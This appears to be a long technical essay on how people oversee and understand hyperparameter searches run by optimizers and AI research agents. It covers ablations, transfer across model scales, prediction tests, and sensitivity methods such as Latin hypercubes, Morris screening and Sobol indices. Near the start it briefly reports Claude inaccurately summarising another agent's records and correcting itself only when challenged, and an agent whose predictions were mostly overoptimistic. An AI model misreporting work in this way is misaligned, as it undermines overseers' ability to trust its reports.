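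On a separate set of real genomic data, the differences nearly disappeared. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the short prompt 0.874, and the best separate attempt 0.876. In one run, the agent kept improving a program's score on the artificial tasks while the program's score on the real data fell from 0.844 to 0.699.

These results don't prove that the agent's explanations were wrong, because a hypothesis can be correct even if writing it down doesn't help the search. The agent's predictions are more direct evidence. If it was learning how the score depended on the code, it should have become better at predicting the effects of its own edits. In the five versions that made predictions, the result fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the predictions didn't improve as the runs went on. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

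The agent in Smith's study wrote a complete series of hypotheses, tests and revisions, and none of it was necessary for the gains. This matters for anyone who reads an agent's log. Smith also concludes that such agents only sample and recombine what they learned in training, but one task and one language model, GLM-4.7, are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Agents can also misdescribe their own records. When Prime Intellect asked Claude to summarize the two agents' work, Claude said that in one phase of the project Codex had never repeated a result with different seeds. Codex had done so, but had named the files differently. Claude corrected the error when somebody challenged it, and the run files confirmed the correction.

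### Reasons that come with measurements

An agent's stated reason for a change is much more useful when the log includes a measurement that could have contradicted it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents that improved three training recipes, with each agent responsible for one area, such as data or optimization. The log records the hypothesis, code change, score and running time for all 1,197 trials, along with the reason for any failure. The agents kept 45 edits. Another 592 produced valid scores but no improvement, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on time, size or accuracy.

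In one project, the recipe had to train a language model within a fixed time. An agent found that some attention layers were using a slow routine. It changed the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use a faster routine, and the recorded running time fell. A later trial used the time saved to train on more data, which raised the benchmark score by 0.0334, more than half of the project's total gain of 0.0626.

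The gain of 0.0334 came from two changes together, although the log records it under the trial that added data. That trial depended on the time freed by the faster routine. A table of scores alone would not have shown this dependence. The running times support the agent's explanation because they measure the time the first change saved.

Ning and colleagues also tested whether the shared log helps the agents. In a second project, agents with the log found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents that saw little more than the current best score found three. Much of the benefit may have come from knowing that the best recipe was already close to the limit on evaluation time. Agents without the log exceeded that limit in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for agents with it. The comparison had one run of each kind, and it measured the value of the log as a whole, so it provides little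 evidence about the effect of any single edit in the log.

### Ablations by agents

Agents could make this kind of checking much easier. They write readable code, and version control lets anyone restore an earlier version and run a comparison that the search skipped. Removing each of Karpathy's 20 edits in turn, with eight seeds for each version and for the full set, would take 168 runs, about a quarter of the number the agent used to find the edits. The agent could do nearly all of the work. Later edits sometimes depend on earlier ones, so a few removals would need repairs to the code.

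Current evidence suggests that agents seldom do this unless asked. Prime Intellect found that its agents kept adding components and used only about 5% of their runs to try removing any. Safdar and Saadeldin report that their agent almost always followed an accepted change with an ablation of the new component. But judging by the one-line descriptions in their log of the CIFAR-10 experiments, only the first accepted change was clearly followed by an ablation. After the others, the agent usually moved on to something else or pushed the same setting further.

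The keep-or-revert rule discourages ablations, because removing a useful part lowers the score. In Safdar and Saadeldin's log, the test that put feedforward networks in only one stage is marked "discarded", with a change of −1.11 points. But it was one of the most informative trials in the project, because it showed that one stage was enough for about 95% of the gain. An agent judged by the number of improvements it finds has no reason to run such a trial. Giving the agent a separate set of trials for ablations that don't count against its score would remove this conflict.

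Researchers can also combine the agent with an optimizer that keeps an explicit model of the search space. Centaur, the hybrid from the autoresearch benchmark, uses CMA-ES, whose covariance matrix people can inspect as a rough map of the space, although it covers only settings on a fixed list.

Code edits can't be treated as settings until somebody writes each one as an on/off switch. Agents can do this easily, and the 20 kept edits would then become 20 settings with two values each. Those settings have about a million combinations, too many to run, but results from a subset could be used to fit a model of the main effects and the most likely interactions. The agent would still have to run some combinations that it expects to do badly.

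## When knowledge near the winner is enough

Running configurations that will probably do badly takes computing time, and most people arguably don't need the results. Nobody plans to deploy a model trained at a very bad learning rate. Most decisions, such as whether to approve a small change, concern configurations close to the winner, where an optimizer has run the most trials. *HyperTendril* (2020), which describes a visual tool for tuning, reports that practitioners usually looked at fewer than ten of the best configurations and then searched around them.

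Global summaries can also mislead. In the earlier example, one disastrous learning rate out of ten produced nearly all the variance. Adding more disastrous values to the range could raise the learning rate's importance score without changing anything about the configurations people would use.

### A simple surface near the best point

Lourie and colleagues provide the best evidence that a simple description can capture how results vary near the best configuration. The quadratic approximation that fitted much of their language model's surface also covered 34% of random trials for an image classifier and 57% for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

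The approximation also predicts how often random search will find good scores. Let $y^*$ be the best attainable loss. Configurations with a loss within $t$ of $y^*$ fill an ellipsoid whose width, in each direction that affects the loss, is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. If there are $\gamma$ such directions and the trials cover the space evenly, then

$$P(\text{loss} \le y^* + t) \propto t^{\gamma/2}$$

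Lourie and colleagues call $\gamma$ the effective number of hyperparameters. If 10% of random trials land within 0.2 of the best loss, then 5% will land within 0.1 when $\gamma = 2$, but only 1.25% when $\gamma = 6$. An analyst can use the spread of good scores to estimate $\gamma$, $y^*$ and, with an added noise term, the variation between seeds. From 48 trials, Lourie and colleagues could also put useful confidence bands on the improvement from further search.

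The estimates of $\gamma$ were small. The effective number of settings was about two for three image classifiers with seven settings each, and about one for two sentence models with five. If the outcome barely changes in most directions, an overseer has much less to learn.

These inferences depend on random search because the formula assumes independent trials from a fixed distribution. An optimizer's trials meet neither condition. An optimizer that keeps returning to good configurations produces many scores near the best one, as a small $\gamma$ would. Fitting the formula to the optimizer's record could therefore make a system look simpler than it is.

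### Tolerances and the trials they take

An overseer can measure the curvature around a known winner without any random search, because somebody can choose the trials. If the winner is at the bottom of the bowl and the overseer will accept a loss increase of $\varepsilon$, setting $j$ can move on its own by up to

$$\delta_j = \sqrt{2\varepsilon / H_{jj}}$$

where $H_{jj}$ is the curvature along that setting. For the earlier loss, $4(a - 0.5)^2 + (b - 0.5)^2$, an allowance of 0.04 lets $a$ move by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2.

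Separate tolerances aren't enough if settings interact. Suppose the extra loss is $p^2 + q^2 + 1.8pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the deviations of two settings from their best values. Raising either setting 0.1 above its best value adds 0.01 to the loss. Raising both by 0.1 adds 0.038, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount adds only 0.002. An engineer who checks each setting separately would miss this difference.

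Estimating curvature takes few trials if they are far enough apart. With noise of 0.02, three trials at $a = 0.3$, 0.5 and 0.7 estimate the curvature along $a$ to within about 15%. If the outer trials are at 0.45 and 0.55, the same precision takes 768 trials. A wider quadratic region can therefore reduce the number of trials needed, because it allows them to be farther apart.

A full quadratic in $d$ settings has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients, or 28 for six settings. One way to estimate them is to run the winner, one trial on each side of it for each setting, and one trial for each pair of settings. For the 13 numerical settings in the autoresearch benchmark, this takes 105 five-minute runs, or about nine hours, compared with 24 hours for a single search. Noise may require some repeats. If the fitted surface slopes at the winner, the search stopped before reaching the optimum or the best value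 lies at the edge of the range.

### When the optimum moves

A local map describes one model, trained on one dataset for a certain time. Teams often tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one, so they need to know how the best settings change with model size.

In some studies, researchers could predict well which settings would suit a larger model. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, tuned a model with 50 million parameters and reused the settings at about 600 times the computation without retuning, using rules that adjust each setting for width, depth, batch size and training length. At the larger scale, separate settings for each type of module still reached a given loss 1.32 times as fast as shared ones, down from 2.3 times at the small scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues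 don't know whether the advantage shrank because the transfer was imperfect or because large models benefit less. *μpscaling small models* (2026) also found that the best settings generally carried over between widths under suitable scaling rules. In a less formal example, Karpathy's 20 edits sped up a model twice as deep as the one the agent worked on.

Without the adjustments, transfer can fail even when only the training length changes. At a fixed batch size, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fitted a quadratic to the results from eight learning rates at each training length and found an exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.5. For training 16 times as long, the first rule divides the learning rate by 4 and the second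 by 2.4. That paper suggests that 0.32 may be universal, but *Truncate or Not?* (2026) found it too small for looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly.

The best learning rate can move in the opposite direction if the batch size changes too. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the best learning rate fell with more training data at a fixed batch size, but rose when the researchers scaled the batch size and learning rate together. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the best learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 for the same amount of data.

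Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, work out when a shift like this matters. A small shift raises the loss very little, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. They prove that, with enough compute, tuning a small model beats tuning the target directly only if the optimum's distance from its final position shrinks faster than the square root of the remaining gap in loss. In one synthetic task, the best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192, despite a standard scaling rule meant to keep it constant. Curvature measured at one width can be used to estimate how much a given shift would raise the loss, but not how large the shift will be.

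Settings also tend to matter less as models grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran random searches on language models of different sizes. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million, and the effective number of settings fell to one. Tolerances measured on a small model may therefore be stricter than a larger one needs. However, sensitivity fell only slightly in an older transformer design that normalizes the data after each block's main operation instead of before it. The researchers also tried many ways to model how the whole loss surface changes with scale, and none worked consistently.

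These studies mostly concern pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Later training can behave quite differently. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the same nine combinations of values for the learning rate and β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, at all five model sizes.

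On chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine combinations were similar for the two smallest models, with a correlation of 0.70, and for the three largest, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between a model in one group and a model in the other was negative. Averaged over all benchmarks, the best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter model. Training the 4-billion-parameter model for 30% of the full length was enough to identify its best configuration.

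Changing the dataset had a similar effect. On a scale from 0 for the best of the nine configurations to 1 for the worst, the configuration chosen on one preference dataset scored 0 on another for the smallest model, 0.67 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1 for the two largest. Mahadik and colleagues ran each configuration with only one seed, so some reversals may be noise. The choice of configuration still mattered, because in a wider grid for the 4-billion-parameter model, the worst configurations did worse than the model had done before DPO.

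The nine combinations differed by at most a factor of four in each setting. An overseer could reasonably have called the whole grid "near the winner" and still have been wrong about which way to adjust the settings after the model or data changed.

### Faults, new objectives and missing measurements

A typing mistake or a software fault can produce a terrible configuration that nobody would choose. An engineer diagnosing the failure needs to know what happens far from the winner. A quadratic fitted near the winner may be a poor guide, because the loss may rise gently over every tested value and then shoot up just beyond the last one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found sharp "cliffs" beyond which training diverged. The learning rate at which this happened could differ between modules by several orders of magnitude, and it depended on the learning rates of other modules in ways that simple statistical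 models would struggle to predict.

The objective can change as well. For the 4-billion model, Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for chat quality was a fifth of the best one for fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Choosing by validation loss was worse than choosing by either of these measures. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the configuration with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average for chat quality, and for the smallest model it was the worst available. Changing the objective matters less in pretraining. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study found that models with equal pretraining loss had similar abilities on several simple tasks, provided that the training data stayed the same. Even a change of test cases can matter. Two parts of AlphaEvolve's algorithm helped much more on the training games than on the test games.

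Mahadik and colleagues could make these comparisons because they had recorded each configuration's scores on eleven benchmarks. Anyone who cares more about one benchmark than another can reanalyse their results.

Reanalyzing a search record alone can't show how a setting affects an outcome that nobody measured. Suppose two chatbots have identical search records, which contain only settings and losses. Raising dropout doubles how often one chatbot gives dangerous instructions but has no effect on the other. Any analysis of the record must give the same answer for both chatbots, so it will be wrong about at least one. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help. An analyst could assume that safety follows the loss, but would need other evidence to support this.

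Local tolerances can make this worse, because a small effect on the loss is no evidence of a small effect on robustness or safety. If changing dropout barely affects the loss, an overseer may assume it is safe to vary and allow it the widest range.

Saving the trained models takes storage space, but it lets researchers test them later for outcomes that nobody considered during the search. Mahadik and colleagues released their scores but not the trained models, because they lacked the space. An outside researcher who wanted to test those models' resistance to malicious prompts would have to train them again, and the original training runs took about 8,454 GPU-hours.

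### A test of understanding

A practical way to test whether overseers understand a tuned system is to ask them to predict the effects of changing it. They study the search record, then write down the result they expect from each of several specified changes, with a range. Somebody then runs the changes and scores the predictions.

The test needs a definition of "near" before it starts. For example, a near change might keep every setting within the range covered by the best tenth of trials, while a far change moves at least one setting outside it. The two groups should be scored separately because far changes often have much larger effects, so their errors would dominate a combined average. The effects of near changes can be too small to distinguish from noise. If the true effect is 0.01 and the noise is 0.02, a person who always predicts "no change" will look very good. Testing changes at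 the edge of the claimed tolerances, with several seeds each, makes such a misleading score less likely.

The overseers should also have to predict better than the optimizer's surrogate model, since otherwise they could succeed by copying its predictions. Comparing them with a second group that predicts without the record would show how much of their success comes from the record and how much from general experience.

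Researchers have already run parts of this test on language models. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models the earlier experiments from a research run and asked them to predict the score of another. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Over 1,173 experiments, using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61, and using the best score so far gave 0.56. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that noise alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21.

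Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested predictions for 269 changes to machine-learning programs, about half of them intended to make the result worse. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time and explained 49% of the variance. Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes, with the predicted change rising by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change, but any imperfect forecaster tends to show this pattern. Their figures also imply that when Opus predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were somewhat too large. A test for overseers should check the average actual change for a given prediction, since overseers will have the prediction before they know the outcome.

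*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on near and far changes. In the study, one language model was trained to propose changes to training recipes, and a second predicted the gain from each proposal using a fixed record of 100 experiments. At first, the second model picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. As the first model learned to make different proposals, this fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

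Part of the cause was that the training rewarded proposals that the second model overrated, but distance from the record also mattered. On one set of later proposals, the second model was right 46% of the time with the original record and 61% of the time with a record that included results from newer proposals.

No published study appears to give people an optimizer's search record, ask them to predict the results of specified changes, and score near and far changes separately. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts predicted which of two research ideas would work better. Working in groups of five, they were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance, but the ideas came from conference papers, not from a search. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) had people tune a network by hand and recorded the settings they chose. In *Guided Hyperparameter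 Tuning Through Visualization and Inference* (2021), users of a tuning dashboard identified the settings they thought most important and rated their confidence. Such reports are easier to collect than predictions, but they don't show whether the users were right.

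## Setting aside trials for space-filling designs and sensitivity analysis

Predicting the effect of a large change to a configuration requires results from configurations far from it, and an optimizer tends to collect few of these. The direct remedy is to reserve some trials for configurations chosen without regard to earlier results. Many of these trials will do badly, so they have to be placed to make each one as informative as possible.

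### Why changing one setting at a time falls short

The most familiar plan starts from a default configuration, changes one setting, puts it back and changes another. This measures each setting's effect only at the default. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example with three settings. The score is 1 if the first setting is in the lower half of its range and exactly one of the other two is in its upper half, and 0 otherwise. If the default has the first setting in its upper half, changing either of the others alone leaves the score at 0, so an analyst would wrongly dismiss both.

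The trials also cover very little of the space, a problem that *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) raises about sensitivity analyses in leading journals. If the default for each of 14 settings is at the centre of its range, every configuration that changes only one setting lies inside a ball that fills about 0.004% of the space.

One-at-a-time analysis is still common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) counted 30 such analyses among 64 medical papers and 9 among 33 computer science papers. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) tested 25 changes to its own training settings, one at a time. The scores ranged from 0.254 to 0.315, while the unchanged baseline ranged from 0.224 to 0.362 across five seeds. The paper concludes that no setting degrades performance, but variation this large between seeds could hide a sizeable effect, and the test did not include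 combinations of changes.

Varying several settings together also gives more precise estimates than varying one at a time. With three on/off switches and eight runs, a one-at-a-time plan could run the default and each single change twice, so each effect compares two runs with two others. Running all eight combinations once compares four runs with four for every switch, which cuts the standard error by 29%. The same runs also measure the interactions. In a worked example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a design of this kind found an effect and an interaction that the one-at-a-time plan had missed, and it gave confidence intervals about a third narrower with slightly fewer experiments.

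The number of combinations doubles with each switch, but a carefully chosen fraction of them may be enough. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five optional ingredients of small language models. With each switch coded as +1 or −1, it ran the 16 of the 32 combinations whose codes multiply to +1. If $z_c$ is the code of one switch in configuration $c$, and $y_c$ is the loss, the switch's effect is

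$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{16} z_c\,y_c$$

For a pair of switches, $z_c$ is the product of their codes. The design separates all single and pairwise effects from one another. It can't separate a pair's interaction from the three-way interaction of the remaining switches, so the results rely on three-way interactions being small. The study ran each configuration with two seeds. The same 32 runs could have covered all 32 combinations once, which would have separated these effects but given no direct measure of the noise.

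When some choices have more than two options, a program can pick which fraction of the possible designs to run. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) plans 242 runs out of 30,720 possible designs for systems that look up documents before answering. Its program starts with 242 random designs and repeatedly swaps one for whichever candidate most improves the overall precision of the estimated effects. The plan still allows correlations of up to 0.30 between three-way and two-way interactions, because 242 runs were too few to meet a stricter limit.

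### Spreading trials over continuous ranges

Most settings in a tuning problem are numeric, and testing only two values of each can't reveal a bowl-shaped effect. A grid with more values can, if there is enough compute to run it. *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (Hudson, van den Hoogen and Atzmueller, 2024) builds on a grid of 12,960 variants of a network that detects faulty machine bearings, each trained on seven datasets. The grid showed which settings mattered, which pairs interacted, and that the best filter width in the first layer varied with the data. It couldn't show why wide filters helped, so Hudson and colleagues tested one suspected reason, high-frequency noise, by removing high frequencies from the recordings. They found that noise was not the main explanation.

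Grids become unaffordable quickly, and they repeat the same few values of every setting. A *space-filling design* spreads a chosen number of trials evenly instead. *Latin hypercube sampling* is a simple way to make one:

1. Divide each setting's range into as many equal intervals as there are trials.
2. For each setting, shuffle the interval numbers and give one to each trial.
3. Pick a random value inside each assigned interval.

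Here is a design with five trials and three settings from the autoresearch benchmark. For simplicity, it uses the middle of each interval. The learning rate's intervals are equal on a logarithmic scale because its range runs from 0.005 to 0.2.

| Trial | Learning rate (interval) | Weight decay (interval) | Warmup fraction (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 (1) | 0.15 (2) | 0.15 (3) |
| 2 | 0.015 (2) | 0.45 (5) | 0.03 (1) |
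| 3 | 0.032 (3) | 0.25 (3) | 0.27 (5) |
| 4 | 0.066 (4) | 0.05 (1) | 0.09 (2) |
| 5 | 0.138 (5) | 0.35 (4) | 0.21 (4) |

Every column uses each interval once. Five independent random draws would miss about a third of a setting's intervals on average. With $n$ trials, the rule in *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search* (2019) amounts to

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j(i) + r_{ij}}{n}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the position of setting $j$ in trial $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shuffle $\pi_j$ supplies an interval number from 0 to $n-1$, and $r_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

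Two shuffles can put the intervals in the same order by chance. Those two settings then rise together and their effects can't be separated, even though each column still covers its range evenly. A program can avoid this by drawing many designs and keeping one with low correlations between columns. The largest correlation in the table is 0.3.

*Quasi-random* sequences place each new trial where it tends to fall in a gap between earlier ones. For the first setting, a Halton sequence takes its values from the trial number, written in base 2 with its digits reversed after the point. Trial 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Trial 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 1/4. The next two values are 3/4 and 1/8. The second setting uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9, and later settings use larger primes.

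With 14 settings, the last two use bases 41 and 43. Over the first 40 trials, one takes the values 1/41, 2/41, 3/41 and so on while the other takes 1/43, 2/43, 3/43 and so on, so they rise almost exactly together. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017) describes scrambling, which permutes the digits and breaks up such patterns. It also describes random shifting, which adds a random amount to all of a setting's values and subtracts 1 from any that pass 1.

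A Sobol sequence uses base 2 for every setting but visits the halves, quarters and eighths in a different order for each. If each setting's range is divided into 128 equal intervals, the first 128 trials put exactly one value in each interval. Franceschi and colleagues note that one can keep adding trials to a Sobol sequence, while a larger Latin hypercube may need a fresh sample. *CWM* (2025), which describes a code-writing model, used Sobol sequences to choose batch sizes and learning rates for models of several sizes. A wide range of values came within 1% of the best loss, but results got worse rapidly outside it. Trials from an optimizer that stayed inside that range would have given little evidence of how rapidly results worsened beyond it.

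### Morris screening

Once the trials have run, the analyst still has to turn them into effects. *Morris screening* is a cheap way to find settings that hardly matter. It repairs the one-at-a-time plan by repeating it from many starting points:

1. Divide each range into a few levels and start from a random configuration on this grid.
2. Change one setting by a fixed step $\Delta$ and run the new configuration.
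3. Leave that setting at its new value and change another, until every setting has changed once.
4. Start again from a new random configuration.

One pass through $k$ settings is a trajectory of $k + 1$ trials, and each neighbouring pair gives an *elementary effect*:

$$E_i = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

Here $e_i$ means that only setting $i$ changes. After $r$ trajectories, each setting has $r$ elementary effects, measured at different values of the other settings. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) summarizes them by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the mean of their absolute values $\mu^*_i$. A setting with a low $\mu^*$ probably matters little. If $\mu^*$ is high and $\sigma$ is low, the effect is much the same everywhere.

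The earlier loss, $4(a - 0.5)^2 + (b - 0.5)^2$, shows how elementary effects of opposite sign can cancel. On a grid of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a step of 2/3, $a$ can rise from 0 to 2/3 or from 1/3 to 1, giving elementary effects of −1.33 and +1.33. Their plain average is about zero, while $\mu^*$ is 1.33 for $a$ and 0.33 for $b$, the correct ratio of four to one.

In this example $\sigma$ is also about 1.33 for $a$, although the settings don't interact. *Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters Using Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Ojha, Timmis and Nicosia, 2022) describes a large $\sigma$ as a sign of strong interaction. Iooss and Lemaître more carefully allow that curvature can also produce one. Most tuning losses are curved, so a high $\sigma$ by itself is weak evidence of an interaction.

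Noise also raises $\mu^*$, because errors don't cancel when absolute values are averaged. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, a setting with no effect will have a $\mu^*$ of about 0.034 with this step. Adding a dummy setting that the code never reads gives an estimate of the $\mu^*$ that noise alone produces.

Iooss and Lemaître illustrate the method with a simple formula for river flooding that has eight inputs. Five trajectories, or 45 evaluations, were enough to show that three inputs had no influence on either the flood level or the cost of the dyke, so later analyses could fix them. The same evaluations also showed that the flood level depended linearly on its inputs, without interactions, while four inputs had nonlinear or interacting effects on the cost.

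### First-order and total Sobol indices

Morris screening ranks settings but doesn't divide up the variation in the outcome. Sobol indices do. (They share only their inventor with Sobol sequences.) The *first-order index* is the share that functional ANOVA gives to a setting alone. The *total index* adds every interaction that involves the setting:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

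$Y$ is the outcome, $X_i$ is the setting, and $X_{-i}$ is all the other settings. The first formula measures how much the average outcome varies as the setting changes. The second measures how much the outcome would still vary, on average, if all the other settings were fixed. The difference $S_{T_i} - S_i$ is the share of variation due to the setting's interactions with the others.

For the three-setting example at the start of this section, the indices are:

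| Setting | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | 0 | 2/3 |
| Third | 0 | 2/3 |

The second setting has no effect on average, because whether it should be high or low depends entirely on the third. Ojha and colleagues write that a low first-order index means a negligible influence, which would be badly wrong for this setting. Only a total index near zero justifies fixing a setting anywhere in its range. The total indices add up to 2 because each interaction counts once for every setting in it.

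The direct way to estimate the indices starts with two independent sets of $N$ configurations, A and B. For each setting $i$, the analyst makes a third set, $A_i$, by copying A and replacing only that setting's values with those from B. Matching configurations in A and $A_i$ differ in one setting, so their results give the total index:

$$S_{T_i} \approx \frac{1}{2N\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_{A,n} - y_{A_i,n}\big)^2$$

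Matching configurations in B and $A_i$ have only setting $i$ in common, so the covariance of their results, divided by the variance, gives the first-order index for that setting. With $k$ settings, the design takes $N(k+2)$ trials. Noise inflates the total indices, and the analyst has to subtract the excess. For example, if the recorded losses have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, every setting's total index is 0.16 too high.

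Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's sensitivity index to within 10% can take 10,000 model evaluations, though quasi-random sequences sometimes reduce this tenfold. Morris screening is often a good substitute. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) uses it for a computationally demanding simulation of blood flow, citing earlier evidence that its results agree well with total sensitivity indices.

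Newer estimators work from any existing sample that covers the space properly. For a first-order index, they sort the trials into bins by one setting and compare the bins' averages. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) applied this method to 10,696 weights of a neural network and classed 209 as relevant. The indices kept by a looser cutoff added up to 1.14. First-order indices of independent inputs can't add up to more than 1, so noise still inflated them. An optimizer's record would add a different error, because its trials don't follow the intended distribution.

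### A budget for 14 settings

Each run in the autoresearch benchmark takes five minutes, so one GPU can complete about 288 a day. If nothing crashes, the methods cost:

| Method | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time, two changes per setting | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| Morris screening, 10 trajectories | 10 × 15 = 150 | 12.5 hours |
| Surrogate, 150 trials to fit it and 30 to check it | 180 | 15 hours |
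| Direct Sobol indices, $N = 512$ | 512 × 16 = 8,192 | 28 days |
| Every combination of two values per setting | 16,384 | 57 days |

Four weeks is far too long to spend on a model that trains in five minutes. The usual compromise is to fit a surrogate to one or two hundred spread-out trials and compute the Sobol indices from its predictions, which take almost no compute. The same calculation goes wrong with an optimizer's record, but here the surrogate has data from the whole space.

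Iooss and Lemaître tested this on the dyke's cost, using the five inputs that mattered, by comparing a Gaussian process fitted to 100 evaluations with the real formula. The total index of the river's flow rate was 45.5% with the surrogate and 48.2% with the formula. They reported that all the errors were below 15%, but one total index was off by 17% (21.0% instead of 25.3%). The problem is much harder with fourteen settings and noisy training runs.

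The surrogate therefore needs a test on trials that the analyst kept out of the fit:

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for held-out trial $i$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average held-out result. A surrogate that predicts every result exactly scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The flood surrogate scored 0.99, compared with 0.75 for a straight-line model. Noise lowers the best possible score. With the figures above, noise makes up 16% of the variance, so even a perfect model of the average loss would score about 0.84.

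The held-out trials must come from the spread-out design, because trials near the winner would test the surrogate only where it has plenty of data. Thirty held-out trials give a rough score. Cross-validation gives a steadier one by leaving out each tenth of the design in turn. A high score can still mislead if one setting accounts for 90% of the variance, because a surrogate that captures only that setting's effect can score 0.9 without capturing the effects of the other 13. Refitting the surrogate after narrowing that setting's range would show whether it captures any other effects.

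### Google's advice on when to explore

The tuning guide quoted in earlier sections is part of Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, first published in 2023. The five researchers and engineers who wrote it present it as their opinions at the time of writing, and Google describes it as a living document. The guide recommends quasi-random search while the aim is to understand the problem, and Bayesian optimization for the final stage of finding the best configuration.

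For each round of experiments, Google advises sorting the settings into three groups. *Scientific* settings are the ones whose effects the team wants to measure. *Nuisance* settings need retuning for each value of a scientific setting so the comparison is fair. *Fixed* settings stay constant, so the conclusions may not hold at other values. In a comparison of network depths, depth is a scientific setting, the learning rate is a nuisance setting, and the activation function might be fixed. Fixing a setting saves trials but is risky if it interacts with a scientific one. For example, the best weight decay usually depends on the model's size.

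The guide then plots the best result found at each value of the scientific setting. If the setting is continuous, it divides the range into slices and plots the best trial in each. The comparison is fair only if the slices have similar numbers of trials. If a setting has no effect and the results differ only by noise of 0.02, the best of 100 trials in one slice will on average beat the best of five in another by 0.027. The values an optimizer samples most often would therefore look better simply because they have more trials.

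Google's *Quasi-random search* gives other reasons for the preference. A team can change the objective afterwards and reanalyse the same trials. It can repeat a study months later even if the search software has changed, and it can run all the trials at once. A best trial at the edge of a range is a good sign that the range should be wider, whereas an optimizer may have ended up there after a few unlucky trials elsewhere.

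Google also claims, from experience, that an adaptive method rarely beats quasi-random search with twice its budget when many trials run in parallel. The autoresearch benchmark ran its trials in sequence, and the optimizers easily beat random search. TPE did far better with 317 trials per seed than random search did with 568. This is consistent with Google's advice, which accepts that Bayesian optimization becomes much more attractive when trials run in sequence, although its results are harder to interpret.

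### Crashes, ranges and empty regions

Spread-out trials waste effort on configurations that don't work. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56% of the random trials in its benchmark ran out of memory. But each of these trials failed within 30 seconds, so the roughly 318 crashes per seed took at most 2.7 of the 24 hours.

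Crashes harm some analyses more than others. One crash in the middle of a Morris trajectory removes two elementary effects, and the direct Sobol formulas also need matching pairs of trials. A surrogate can be fitted to whichever trials succeed, which is a strong reason to prefer one in a space like this, at least until someone removes most of the configurations that can't run.

A pilot of a few dozen trials would show where in the search space trials crash. Google recommends adjusting the search space when a large fraction of trials fail, sometimes by redefining the settings. For example, a team could choose the depth and width first and then limit the batch size to what fits in memory. Running one training step before each trial would catch most of the remaining failures in seconds.

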